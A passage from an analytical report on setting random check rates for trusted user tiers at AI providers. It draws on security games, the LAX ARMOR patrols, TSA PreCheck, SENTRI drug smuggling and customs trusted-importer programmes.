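With a gain of 10, a penalty of 90, a detection rate of 50 percent and an entry cost of 5, the provider has to check 10 percent of trusted users, since (10 − 5) / (0.5 × 100) = 0.10. Ordinary users have no entry cost, so the provider still has to check 20 percent of them.

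| Cost of entering the trusted tier | Check rate needed for trusted users |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 10 or more | 0% |

Exempting trusted users from all checks is safe only if becoming trusted costs an attacker at least as much as they would gain from the attack. In the example, if becoming trusted costs 5 and four-fifths of users are trusted, the provider can reduce its average check rate from 20 percent to 12 percent without making misuse profitable for anyone.

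The square-root rule can check trusted users too rarely by this standard. A trusted user with a ninth of the ordinary risk would be checked at a third of the ordinary rate, or about 6.7 percent here. That rate deters an attacker only if the cost of entry is at least two-thirds of the gain. A tier may have an excellent record because nobody has yet tried to exploit it, and the rule would then lower its check rate further than the entry cost supports.

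The entry cost includes the time and money an attacker spends on looking respectable. When Anthropic asks a small security firm for a business registration at least a year old, an impostor has to plan a year ahead or buy an existing company. Rejections also raise the entry cost. If each application costs 1 and one in five succeeds, an attacker who keeps applying spends 5 on average to get in. Stricter vetting that admits only one in ten would double the entry cost to 10, provided that rejected applicants learn nothing that improves their next attempt.

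The discount for trusted users shrinks as an attacker's potential gain grows. An entry cost of 5 makes little difference to an attacker who could gain 40, for whom the required rates are 62 percent for ordinary users and 54 percent for trusted ones. An attacker can also spread the entry cost over several attacks. If one trusted account can be used for five attacks worth 10 each, the rate needed in the trusted tier rises from 10 percent to nearly 18 percent.

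Refusing trusted users less often has a similar effect because it makes a trusted account more useful to an attacker. If it raises the attacker's gain from 10 to 15, the trusted tier needs a check rate of 19 percent, almost the same as the rate for everyone else. A provider that offers vetted users both fewer refusals and fewer checks therefore needs a much higher entry cost than one that offers only fewer checks.

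The formula covers people who join to attack. An honest member who is tempted later has already paid the entry cost and will ignore it. At a 10 percent check rate, this member would gain 5 on average from misuse. The value of staying in the tier can restrain them, because they would lose it too if a check exposed them. If trusted status is worth 100 to the member, the effective penalty rises from 90 to 190, and a 10 percent rate is enough. Someone who joined only to attack places no such value on membership, so the provider needs a rate high enough for both kinds of user.

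Account thieves are harder to deter because they lose nothing when the provider closes a stolen account. If stealing a login costs 5, the provider would have to check every trusted user to deter them. Phishing-resistant logins and short-lived keys do more against thieves than a higher check rate because they raise the cost of stealing an account.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in what they call security games. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, and an attacker watches the defences before choosing a target. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, as with the announced check rates discussed earlier, and then draws the actual schedule at random.

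A hypothetical airport has one patrol and two terminals, one large and one small. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives a payoff table in which an attacker gains 30 by striking an unguarded target and loses 10 by striking a guarded one. We use those figures for the large terminal and assume that at the small one the attacker gains only 10 if the patrol is absent and again loses 10 if it is there.

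| Patrol's time at the large and small terminals | Attacker's average result at the large terminal | Attacker's average result at the small terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 75% and 25%, in proportion to the gains | 0 | 5 |
| 67% and 33% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The attacker picks the terminal where they would gain more, so the patrol does best when the attacker would gain the same at both. Check rates of 10 percent for trusted users and 20 percent for others follow the same principle, since at those rates an attacker gains nothing in either tier. If the provider checked ordinary users more and trusted users less, attackers would have more reason to apply for trusted status.

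Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in August 2007. They used a program called ARMOR to choose where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, from November, to schedule patrols with dogs. The police supplied information about the targets and the volume of traffic, and the program calculated how often to cover each place and randomly drew a schedule. Pita, Jain and colleagues illustrate this in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, of which C matters least. The program might choose A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent, so road C would still have a checkpoint 30 percent of the time.

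The police had previously tried to vary their checkpoints by hand, which Milind Tambe, a computer scientist who worked on the program, called "simply mixing things up" in *Security from chaos* (2008). Jain and colleagues found that the old schedules never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running, so anyone who saw one on Monday knew there would be none there on Tuesday. James Butts, the head of law enforcement for the city's airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, and if he was right, this pattern was a serious flaw.

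The program also chose which cars to inspect, leaving officers much less discretion. According to Route Fifty, airport employees became more subject to searches, which they weren't used to. They seem to have had an informal exemption, which random selection removed. An AI provider whose reviewers choose accounts by judgement could unintentionally create a similar exemption for familiar customers.

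By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints that the program scheduled. Jain and colleagues report that police detected 30 drug-related offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before the program started. In one stop in January 2009, officers found 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle.

These figures are weak evidence that the schedules caused the improvement. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the number of checkpoints changed during the period, and Pita and colleagues note that it was not a controlled experiment. Drivers carrying drugs may not have studied the schedule, in which case the extra finds would reflect more searching rather than less predictability. Finds might also fall over time if a policy deterred attackers. Jain and colleagues decided against a long trial that alternated old and new schedules, partly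 because attackers would have responded to the mixture they saw rather than to either method alone.

Their simulations better isolate the effect of the schedule. In four versions of the airport's dog-patrol problem, three dog teams on the program's weighted schedule gave the police an average score of 1.11, while six teams spread evenly at random scored −1.47, so weighting the patrols helped more than doubling the number of teams. But the simulated attacker had the aims and knowledge built into the program, so the result shows how well weighting works if the police have described their opponent correctly.

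### Trust earned by a good record

Users can also earn lighter checks by behaving well. A long-standing puzzle in environmental regulation makes this idea attractive. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply a significant part of the time.

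In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation based on two groups of firms, a lenient group that the regulator inspects rarely and a strict group that it inspects often. A firm in the lenient group moves to the strict group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and it can return after passing an inspection. Firms in the strict group then have two reasons to comply, since they avoid a fine and can return to the lenient group.

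Suppose an AI provider requires customers to change their access keys every week. A customer gains 10 a month by ignoring the rule. A check always detects the violation, and the customer then loses that gain and pays a penalty of 10. If the provider checked all customers at the same rate, it would need to check at least 50 percent of them each month to make compliance worthwhile.

If the provider checks 10 percent of the lenient group and 40 percent of the strict group, a customer in the strict group can still gain an average of 2 a month by breaking the rule, but it will stay in that group indefinitely. If it instead complies until a clean check returns it to the lenient group, it can break the rule there and gain an average of 8 a month until it is next caught. Repeating this cycle averages 6.4 a month over the long run, so a patient customer complies in the strict group even though the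 penalty alone is too small to make it do so.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and lets them leave only after an inspection shows that they are complying. The provider in the example could move a random 10 percent of lenient customers into the strict group each month and stop checking the lenient group. The table compares the schemes, including a slower version in which a clean check gives the customer only a one-in-five chance of leaving the strict group.

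| Scheme | Months in which the customer complies | Average check rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rate of 16% | None | 16% |
| Harrington's groups | 20% | 16% |
| Friesen's groups | 20% | 8% |
| Harrington's groups, slow exit | 56% | 27% |
| Friesen's groups, slow exit | 56% | 22% |
| One rate just above 50% | All | Just above 50% |

Both schemes produce some compliance at check rates that would otherwise produce none. Friesen cautions that the cheaper scheme is feasible only under a limited range of conditions. It also depends on customers planning ahead. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's idea in a laboratory by moving participants between groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, and a simple model in which people have limited ability to calculate explained the difference. A provider therefore shouldn't expect customers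 to switch neatly from breaking the rule to keeping it whenever they change groups.

Despite their savings, these schemes are unsuitable for preventing dangerous misuse, because in every two-group row of the table the customer breaks the rule whenever it is in the lenient group. A provider might accept that for late key changes, where it wants the best average behaviour it can get. It can't accept a tier of trusted users who can prepare cyberattacks until a check moves them to a stricter group.

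*Regulatory dealing* proposes another explanation of the puzzle, that the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A provider could make a similar bargain over minor rules, but not over acts that cause great harm the first time.

Some attackers can also acquire a good record at little expense. Someone who runs a genuine business on the service builds one at no extra cost, and can then misuse or sell the account. For an impostor, a year of ordinary requests may cost little more than the subscription. Under the entry-cost formula, a good record justifies fewer checks only to the extent that it would be expensive for an impostor to produce.

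### Requests, sessions or whole accounts

A check rate also needs a unit. Suppose an attacker spreads misuse over 200 sessions and the provider checks 2 percent of sessions, each drawn independently. There is a 98 percent chance that it checks at least one of them. But if a single session reveals the misuse only 10 percent of the time, the provider has just a 33 percent chance of catching the attacker:

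1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.10)^200 = 0.33.

Even that figure holds only if each check is an independent chance to detect the attacker. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten is careless in every session and the other nine disguise every session perfectly. The average detection rate is still 10 percent, but the provider now catches fewer than 10 percent of attackers because checking a well-disguised attacker again doesn't help, and the click farm is the extreme case of this.

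Reviewing everything an account did over a period would expose the click farm, but the provider could check fewer users with the same effort. If each user has 200 sessions, checking 2 percent of them means reading an average of four sessions per user. If the provider instead read all 200 sessions for each account it reviewed, the same effort would cover only 2 percent of accounts. With a detection rate of 90 percent, it would catch the attacker less than 2 percent of the time, far worse than 33 percent.

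Account reviews therefore make sense when they take much less effort than reading every session. Model-written summaries like Anthropic's can reduce that effort. If an account review takes as much effort as ten session checks, the provider can cover 40 percent of accounts and catch the attacker 36 percent of the time. In this example, account reviews work better than session checks if each review takes less effort than about 11 session checks. When single sessions reveal almost nothing, account reviews work better even if they take much more effort than that.

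Checking a fixed share of sessions also treats large and small users very differently. At 2 percent, a company with 10,000 sessions a month gets about 200 checks, while a user with 20 sessions has a one-in-three chance of being checked even once. Hoogstrate and Klaassen reach a related conclusion, that frequent flyers should have a lower chance of inspection on each trip because they pass the inspectors more often. Selecting accounts at random instead of sessions avoids this problem, since heavy and light users of equal risk can have the same chance of review.

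Attackers can respond by spreading the 200 sessions over, say, ten accounts. A 2 percent draw of accounts then has an 18 percent chance of picking at least one of them, but each account contains only a tenth of the pattern. The provider should therefore draw accounts together when they share an organisation, a payment method or other signs of a common owner. Reviewing only one day of activity would also miss an attacker who does a little each day, and a provider that deletes its records after 30 days can't look back further than that.

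Deterrence depends on the chance of being checked at some point during the misuse, so the provider has to convert the rates from the entry-cost example to match how often it runs checks. Suppose an attack takes three months, and reviewing any one month's records has a 50 percent chance of exposing it in time. Randomly checking about 3.4 percent of trusted accounts and 6.9 percent of ordinary accounts each month would then deter the attacker as effectively as the single checks at 10 and 20 percent.

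The provider can vary how thoroughly it reviews the selected accounts. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) considers a venue where screening everyone thoroughly would cause unacceptable delays. Switching at random between thorough screening and a faster method keeps the average delay within the limit while detecting more than the faster method alone. An AI provider could do the same with its reviewers' time. If a full review takes 60 minutes and catches 80 percent of misuse, and a quick one takes 10 minutes and catches 20 percent, giving each to a random half of the selected accounts takes 35 minutes per account on average and catches 50 percent. To choose the mixture, the provider needs to know how much each kind of review catches, which security managers may not know about their own methods, according to the venue study.

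## What happened when airports exempted trusted passengers?

In October 2011 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began giving certain frequent fliers lighter screening at four airports, in a trial that became PreCheck. Models of trusted-traveller programmes rely on assumptions about how well vetting works and what an agency will do with the effort it saves. PreCheck's record, much of it compiled by government auditors, provides evidence on both.

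TSA had tried the idea before PreCheck. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, a programme called Registered Traveler opened at 19 airports in 2007 with extensive background checks on applicants. TSA dropped those checks a year later, reasoning that it already compared every passenger with terrorist watchlists. The programme closed in 2009, and TSA reinstated the background checks for PreCheck.

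### How a passenger becomes a member

Applicants must be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. They visit an enrolment centre with identity documents and give their fingerprints, and TSA looks for them in criminal, immigration and intelligence records. Certain crimes disqualify an applicant, in general for seven years after the court's decision or five years after release from prison. In 2017 TSA's system approved about 74 percent of applicants automatically because nothing disqualifying had turned up, and staff reviewed the rest by hand, according to DHS OIG's *TSA's Adjudication Resources are Inadequate to Meet TSA PreCheck Enrollment Goals* (2017). (DHS OIG is the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, to which TSA belongs.)

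Five years of membership cost $85 in 2014, and by 2024 some members could renew for less than $70. A fee that small would hardly deter an attacker. The main barrier is the need for a clean record, so an attacker who already has one can join for little more than the fee.

Members give a number when they book a flight. TSA's Secure Flight system, which checks all passengers against the watchlists, then instructs the airline to mark the boarding pass. *Aviation Security* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, describes the screening members received at that time. They kept on their shoes, belts and light jackets, and left laptops and permitted liquids in their bags. They walked through a metal detector instead of the body scanner used in the ordinary line.

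Members still have to pass the watchlist check for every flight and put their bags through the X-ray machine. TSA also randomly selects some of them for fuller screening, partly by having the metal detectors pick a share of the people who walk through. Members know this can happen, but TSA doesn't publish the rate, though doing so might deter more people.

Vetting continues after admission. TSA may keep members' fingerprints so that the FBI can check them against new criminal records throughout their membership, Biometric Update reported in January 2026. If a new record appears, TSA can suspend the member while it investigates, usually for less than 30 days, according to TSA. This finds new records much sooner than repeating the background check every five years, but it can't identify a member who has turned to violence and isn't yet known to the police.

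### How the lanes filled with people who had not applied

A PreCheck lane usually takes the place of an ordinary one, so if few members are travelling, it stands half empty while everyone else waits longer. TSA had also set a target of giving expedited screening, its term for the lighter check, to 25 percent of passengers by the end of 2013 and 50 percent by the end of 2014.

The monthly number of passengers who got the lighter check in PreCheck lanes rose from about 2 million in September 2013 to 7.6 million in October and 12.3 million in December. Applications from the general public cannot explain the jump, because TSA did not accept them until that December. TSA had opened lanes at many more airports and greatly expanded two other ways of getting in, automated risk rules and a process called *managed inclusion*.

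| Route into the lane | What TSA knew about the passenger | What it decided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Application or approved list | The result of a background check, or membership of a group such as the armed forces | Which members got fuller screening |
| Automated risk rules | The watchlist result and data about the passenger and flight | Which eligible passengers went to the ordinary line anyway |
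| Managed inclusion | The watchlist result, behaviour in the queue, and a check for traces of explosives | Which ordinary passengers got into the PreCheck lane |

TSA used risk rules to score every passenger on each flight of a participating airline, and passengers with a high enough score got a PreCheck boarding pass for that trip. Because TSA accepted that the scores could be wrong, it randomly sent a percentage of eligible passengers to ordinary screening, with a higher percentage for riskier combinations of data. This is close to a tier with a minimum check rate.

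Under managed inclusion, an officer at the checkpoint used a tablet to randomly assign passengers to the PreCheck lane or the regular one. Passengers sent to the PreCheck lane passed officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour, and then either walked past a dog trained to smell explosives or reached a machine where staff swabbed the hands of selected passengers. After that they got the same light screening as members.

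TSA used chance here to reduce scrutiny, whereas a random check uses it to add scrutiny. Because of the tablet, an attacker could not count on getting the lane with lighter screening. But an attacker sent to the ordinary line had not yet reached the scanners, and could presumably leave and try again later.

By April 2014, only 180,573 people had joined PreCheck by applying to TSA. Another 5.4 million or so were on lists that TSA had accepted from other bodies, mainly the armed forces and the customs agency's own trusted-traveller programmes. Yet 41 percent of all passengers got some form of expedited screening in one week that May. The share was 50 percent by November, according to a TSA official's testimony to Congress described in ASIS's *Precheck Problems*. Some passengers were puzzled, and GAO lists "How did I get TSA PreCheck when I didn't sign up?" as a typical question to TSA's contact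 centre.

TSA said managed inclusion was safer than its baseline screening because passengers in the program were more likely to be screened for explosives. It had tested each component and judged each one effective, but GAO found that it had never tested the whole process. TSA expected to begin that testing in October 2014 and take 12 to 18 months, but could not show auditors a plan. In March 2015, Grover testified to Congress for GAO that the effectiveness of the process was still untested (*Aviation Security*, 2015).

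The gap mattered because some components were doubtful. GAO had reported in 2013 that TSA could not show that its behaviour officers reliably identified dangerous passengers. Research suggests that people who try to detect deception from behaviour are right about 54 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. In early 2014, airports did not always meet TSA's requirements for swabbing hands. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) pointed out that good components can also work badly together. For example, a stressful checkpoint may make so many passengers agitated that officers cannot pick out the suspicious ones.

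### A convicted felon in the PreCheck lane

In June 2014 a TSA officer checking documents recognised a traveller from news coverage. The traveller, whose boarding pass carried the PreCheck mark, had once belonged to a domestic terrorist group and had served years in prison for murder and offences involving explosives.

The officer reported this to a supervisor, who told the officer to take no further action and let the traveller use the PreCheck lane. A whistleblower complained, and the inspector general investigated. DHS OIG's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) found that the traveller had never applied for membership and had not entered the lane through managed inclusion. The automated risk rules had granted the lighter check for that flight.

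TSA could not produce the traveller's vetting results because Secure Flight deletes those records within seven days of a trip. The officer had followed the rules, which allowed extra screening when an officer could explain, from observation, why a person might be a threat. This traveller showed no suspicious signs, and the officer believed that only supervisors and behaviour specialists could redirect someone on other grounds.

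The inspector general recommended restricting PreCheck to known members of trusted groups. TSA refused, arguing that if intelligence or law enforcement agencies had thought the traveller posed an elevated risk to aviation, they would have put that person on a watchlist. The inspector general answered that not being on a watchlist doesn't make a passenger low-risk. TSA's membership rules support that answer, since they exclude people convicted of any of 28 crimes even if they aren't on a watchlist.

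TSA did accept a second recommendation, to clarify when officers could send a PreCheck passenger to the ordinary line. It also pointed to the other protections in PreCheck lanes, including random hand swabs, dogs at 37 airports and body scanners at 68.

A single case doesn't show how often the rules made such mistakes, and nothing suggests that this traveller planned any harm. But it does expose a design flaw. TSA would have rejected this person after a full background check, yet admitted them after a much shallower automated one, so someone with a serious criminal record had a better chance of light screening if they didn't apply. When there are several ways into a tier, an attacker can choose the one with the weakest vetting.

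### Fewer exceptions and a backlog of applications

In 2015, TSA revised the formula behind the risk scores and used managed inclusion less. Together these changes cut the number of people getting expedited screening by 20 percent, according to AMU Edge's *TSA has followed guidance issued in 2014*, which summarises a later GAO report.

In the 2016 budget year, TSA also spent $2.1 million marketing PreCheck to attract more applicants, up from $273,000 two years earlier. Lines grew that summer, partly because of changes to airport screening, and enrolments nearly doubled within weeks of mid-May.

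TSA had opened more enrolment centres but had not added people to judge the difficult cases. When the campaign began, 12 of the 27 posts for that work were vacant. By July about 68,000 applications were waiting, more than four times as many as in April. TSA aimed to begin reviewing an application within five working days, but from June to September the average wait was 20 to 50. It borrowed dozens of staff from other agencies, though one official considered only about 7 percent of them proficient.

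An agency that stops admitting people on little evidence has to vet more applicants properly, and it needs experienced staff for the hard cases. DHS OIG found that TSA had planned for more applications but not for reviewing them. It did not find that the rush had led TSA to approve dangerous applicants.

Since then, the number of people who have applied and passed has grown greatly. TSA (2023) announced 15 million members, and *TSA PreCheck Reaches Record 20 Million Members* (Clarke, 2024) gives the latest figure in the table. The groups counted in the last column differ slightly from year to year.

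| Date | Members who applied to TSA | Eligible through TSA or another listed programme |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 0.18 million | 5.6 million |
| January 2017 | 4.3 million | 12.8 million |
| March 2023 | 15 million | 32 million |
| August 2024 | 20 million | More than 40 million |

According to a 2026 TSA document, some groups still get PreCheck without applying individually, including members of the military and employees of the Department of Homeland Security.

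### How much the checks detect

Randomly selecting members for full screening helps only if full screening finds weapons. If a member isn't selected, only the light check can find a weapon.

The DHS inspector general's office tested how well checkpoints detected threats in practice in 2015 by sending undercover testers through them. That November, it told Congress that a departmental review of the problems the office had uncovered had already led to significant changes in TSA's leadership, operations, training and policy. Most of the details were too sensitive for a public hearing. TSA planned to improve its technology, personnel and procedures together, because even the best scanner is useless if its operator is badly trained. GAO was still asking for better oversight of screeners in June 2016, according to beSpacific's *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*.

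Exempting a passenger from the full check reduces security only by what that check would have found and the light check misses. If the full check misses most weapons, the exemption reduces security only a little, but random full checks also add little.

### The case in PreCheck's favour

Mark Stewart of the University of Newcastle in Australia and John Mueller of Ohio State University reached a much more favourable verdict in 2016. They modelled all the layers of security that might deter or stop a passenger from bringing down an airliner with a bomb. They estimated that these layers reduce the risk of such an attack by at least 98 percent, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016).

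With PreCheck, the reduction in risk rises to about 99 percent, a gain of one percentage point that would halve the remaining risk. Skift, a travel news site, attributed the gain to the extra vetting of applicants, balanced against the random movement of passengers into and out of the light lane. Across the assumptions Stewart and Mueller tried, PreCheck lowered risk by 1 percent at best and raised it by 0.1 percent at worst. Managed inclusion made no difference to risk.

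They also estimated that PreCheck saves TSA $110 million a year, and that admitting 10 percent of ordinary passengers through managed inclusion could save another $11 million.

The study shows that PreCheck can be safe under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't measure its actual safety. Stewart and Mueller had to assume, for example, that one passenger in 100 million is very likely to be a terrorist and that air marshals are on 5 percent of flights. Their finding that managed inclusion is harmless also comes from a model of a process that TSA had not tested as a whole.

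Real attacks are too rare to show how PreCheck has affected security. TSA oversaw the screening of about 708 million passengers in 2015. If one passenger in 100 million were a terrorist, about seven would try to board each year. If security stopped 98 percent of them, one would succeed about every seven years, and if it stopped 99 percent, about every 14 years. An analyst would need many decades of records to tell those rates apart, and attackers and scanners would both have changed in the meantime. A long period without a bombing is weak evidence that PreCheck deters anyone, and an attack by a single member wouldn't prove that it had made flying more dangerous. Auditors can learn more from who gets into the PreCheck lane and why, and from how quickly the lines move.

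In a set of slides, Mueller and Stewart put a passenger's chance of dying in a terrorist attack on a given flight between 2002 and 2015 at 1 in 105 million worldwide. They suggested that with a risk this small, it may make more sense to keep security about as good as it is and make it cheaper, and that expanding PreCheck would do that.

That argument is reasonable if the aim is to save money. The claim that PreCheck makes flying safer is separate, and in RAND's model it depended on moving the saved effort to the ordinary line. TSA's budget request for 2015 counted $100 million in savings from PreCheck and related programmes, mostly from employing 1,441 fewer full-time-equivalent staff. TSA gave up that money instead of using it to search other passengers more carefully.

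### PreCheck in 2026

In February 2026, during a government shutdown, the homeland security secretary said that PreCheck was suspended, but TSA then said that it was still operating (Swenson, 2026, *TSA says PreCheck is still operational*). TSA's plans for changing how members prove their identity include an electronic ID that they confirm with a selfie and wider use of face matching at checkpoints. These measures make it harder to impersonate a member, but they don't show what the member intends to do.

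In September TSA introduced Gateside, which lets PreCheck members go through security when they aren't flying, for example to meet a friend at the gate. A member applies one to three days ahead and gets a free one-day pass that can cover several entries (Schlappig, 2026, *Cool*). Children without PreCheck can come too if the member registers them. Visitors still go through screening, but TSA now uses a status designed for passengers to decide who can enter the secure area without a ticket.

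Gateside began at 13 airports and expanded to hundreds more in October, but within days TSA reversed the expansion without announcing it. KSL's *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago* reports that the airport in Norfolk, Virginia, found out from people who complained that they could no longer apply. *TSA scales back airport gate access program for non-passengers* (Betz, 2026) reports that TSA had announced 314 locations but later said it was keeping to 13 while it evaluated participation and the effect on security.

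Airport workers are another trusted group, with access to secure areas closed to passengers. In November, Newhouse reported that TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports (*Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, 2026). Some workers kept active badges for months after security notices that should have disqualified them.

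## What have customs agencies learned from trusted lanes and random inspections?

At the US-Mexico land border, vetted commuters can use a faster lane under a programme called SENTRI (Secure Electronic Network for Travelers Rapid Inspection). US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs it, inspects members less closely than other drivers. Drug smugglers noticed that they could take advantage of this without joining the programme, by hiding drugs in members' cars.

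### Drugs under the cars of vetted commuters

SENTRI applicants give their fingerprints, attend an interview and register the car they will drive. They must also show where they live and how they support themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* (2014). After admission, CBP rechecks members against its records every 24 hours. The vetting has flaws. GAO's *CBP Trusted Traveler Programs* found that in fiscal year 2012 one enrolment centre rejected 0.2 percent of SENTRI applicants while another rejected 13.6 percent, a gap that may reflect differences in the applicants or in the interviews. But the smugglers' method would have worked even if every vetting decision had been right.

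Members save a lot of time. At San Ysidro, south of San Diego, the SENTRI lane could cut a rush-hour wait from more than two hours to less than 15 minutes. At Stanton Street in El Paso, which only SENTRI members can use, each lane handled 126 vehicles an hour in 2022. The average on the southwest border was 53, according to the Department of Homeland Security.

In San Diego, smugglers watched commuters on both sides of the border to learn their habits. While a car was parked in Mexico, someone took a few seconds to attach magnetic containers of drugs underneath it. The owner drove to work through the SENTRI lane, and someone else removed the containers once the car was parked in the United States. In January 2015, one driver spotted the containers after crossing, took them for a bomb and called the police, who found more than 13 pounds of heroin in six magnetised cylinders.

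By then, investigators had counted 29 cases in the San Diego area since July 2011 in which motorists unknowingly carried drugs under their cars, according to KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border*. Six of those drivers got past the inspectors.

Inspectors caught 23 of the 29 known loads, but their true catch rate can't be worked out from those cases. When the scheme works, the smugglers collect the drugs and the driver never finds out, so nobody counts the case. The six loads that inspectors are known to have missed came to light only because something went wrong after the crossing.

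Even so, the practice is probably rare. SENTRI members made 12.6 million vehicle crossings in 2013. Caleb Mason, a former federal prosecutor, reviewed nearly 10,000 arrests of people caught with hidden drugs at California crossings between 2006 and 2010. The government had dropped about 2 percent of the cases for no obvious reason, and Mason thought those drivers were probably unwitting couriers, inewsource reported. That is around 200 people in five years, and not all of them were SENTRI members.

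Officers often choose drivers for a closer search because they look nervous, and unlike a paid courier, an unwitting one has no reason to be. The smugglers also risk less, because an unwitting courier can't identify them and may go to prison in their place. Seizures alone would have to be very frequent to make smuggling unprofitable. Suppose a load costs 2 to buy and sells for 10. If inspectors seized three loads out of four, the smugglers would spend 8 on four loads and still earn 10 from the one that got through.

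Jackson and colleagues at RAND had anticipated that honest members could be used this way at airports, where only a check at the time of travel could stop it. At the border, that check has to examine the car rather than rely on the driver's behavior. Anyone who steals a vetted user's AI account similarly exploits an honest person's trusted status.

Hiding who belongs to the tier may help too. CBP gave members windshield stickers for years but stopped in 2013, when its booths no longer needed them to identify cars. Many drivers left theirs on, and in 2015 a San Diego business group was urging members to scrape them off because the stickers showed criminals which cars got fewer checks. Even without stickers, though, a smuggler can identify members by watching who uses the lane.

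### The wrongful arrests in El Paso

Smugglers in El Paso hid marijuana in the cars of commuters who used the SENTRI trusted-traveler lane and unknowingly drove it across the border, WVIA (2011) reported. Lookouts watched the lane for people with regular commutes, mostly in Fords. They followed each driver, copied the vehicle identification number from the dashboard and gave it to a corrupt locksmith with access to Ford's database, who cut a duplicate key. At night in Mexico, the gang put bags of marijuana in the trunk. The next day, it opened the parked car in Texas and took them out.

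NBC 5 Dallas-Fort Worth's *Pot Smuggled Into U.S. Via Unsuspecting Commuters* reports that the scheme ran for at least a year and that the FBI believed it moved hundreds of pounds of marijuana a week. Officers sometimes searched a car that was carrying the drugs, but they then arrested the commuter, who did not know the drugs were there.

Over 15 months, they arrested at least five commuters at the same bridge. A jury convicted one, a college student with 112 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, and two others pleaded guilty in exchange for shorter sentences. Mexican authorities arrested three more people, including a doctor and an elementary school teacher who spent over a month in jail. All had passed background checks to get their commuter passes.

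The case failed partly by chance. The judge in the student's trial was uneasy about the verdict and mentioned it to a colleague as they walked to the courthouse parking lot. The colleague had just presided over a trial in which the jury acquitted another commuter with a Ford, a pass and bags of marijuana. Federal agents investigated again with an informant's help, and the court threw out the convictions, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Law-abiding travelers Duped into Smuggling Drugs Across Border* (2011). ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers* reports that one of the smugglers later received a 20-year sentence.

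The searches that led to these arrests found real drugs, so the arrests weren't false alarms in the usual sense. The mistake was to assume that the pass holder had committed the crime. A vetted person's clean record should have made another explanation more plausible, but guilty drivers also often tell prosecutors they didn't know the drugs were there.

Some members knew they were carrying drugs but were forced to do it. Researchers from WOLA, a human rights organisation, visited El Paso in 2011 and heard of trusted commuters whom traffickers had threatened into smuggling. Nobody could say how often this happened, because the victims were afraid to go to the authorities.

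CBP searches some cars in its trusted lanes. After a dog found cocaine in one at Stanton Street, a port official said that members "are not exempt from inspection", according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Cartels Coerce Trusted Traveler to Transport 20 Pounds of Cocaine*. GAO reported in 2025 that CBP had begun to place large vehicle scanners ahead of the officer's booth at some crossings. Previously, officers generally used them only on vehicles they had picked out after an interview. Scanning cars before anyone has judged their drivers is better suited to finding planted loads.

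CBP's data indicate that trusted travellers commit fewer border violations than others, according to GAO's *Programs Provide Benefits but Enrollment Processes Could Be Strengthened*. This is to be expected of people who have passed a background check, but officers also search them less. They would therefore have fewer recorded violations even if they broke the rules as often as other travellers.

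### Fewer examinations for trusted importers

CBP has a similar programme for companies, the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which began in November 2001. Importers, carriers and other firms agree to meet security standards, such as controlling the seals on shipping containers and screening employees, and CBP sends specialists to confirm that they do. In return, CBP lowers the risk scores of members' shipments, which should mean fewer examinations. By September 2016 the programme had 11,490 members, and their shipments made up more than half of US imports by value.

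In its early years, the programme gave companies these benefits before anyone had visited them to check their security. According to GAO's *Cargo Security*, CBP at first relied on the companies' own accounts of their security, their history of complying with customs law, and any intelligence about them. Importers now start at the lowest of three levels and move up after passing an inspection of their security practices.

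According to CBP's guide for members, shipments from importers at the middle level were about 3.5 times less likely to undergo a security examination than those of non-members, and shipments from the top level were nine times less likely. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) checked this claim against CBP's own data for 2011 to 2015. In its preliminary analysis, members' shipments did not consistently have lower examination rates, fewer holds or shorter processing times.

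The programme's managers were surprised, and when they investigated, they found what appeared to be errors in the data or in the formulas that processed them. GAO concluded that the data were too unreliable to show whether members had received what CBP promised. CBP had been using the system since 2012 without regularly reviewing its data.

A customs agency that doesn't know how often it examines its trusted members can't tell how large an exemption it has given them. It also can't tell whether seizures are low because the companies are following the rules or because it rarely examines them, or whether it is meeting a minimum check rate.

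GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (January 2026), a follow-up review of the programme, found that about 480 of nearly 11,000 members, or 4 percent, had been involved in security incidents from the 2020 to the 2024 budget years. These members' roughly 2,200 incidents, about half of which involved drugs, made up only 1 percent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, although members brought in more than half of imports by value.

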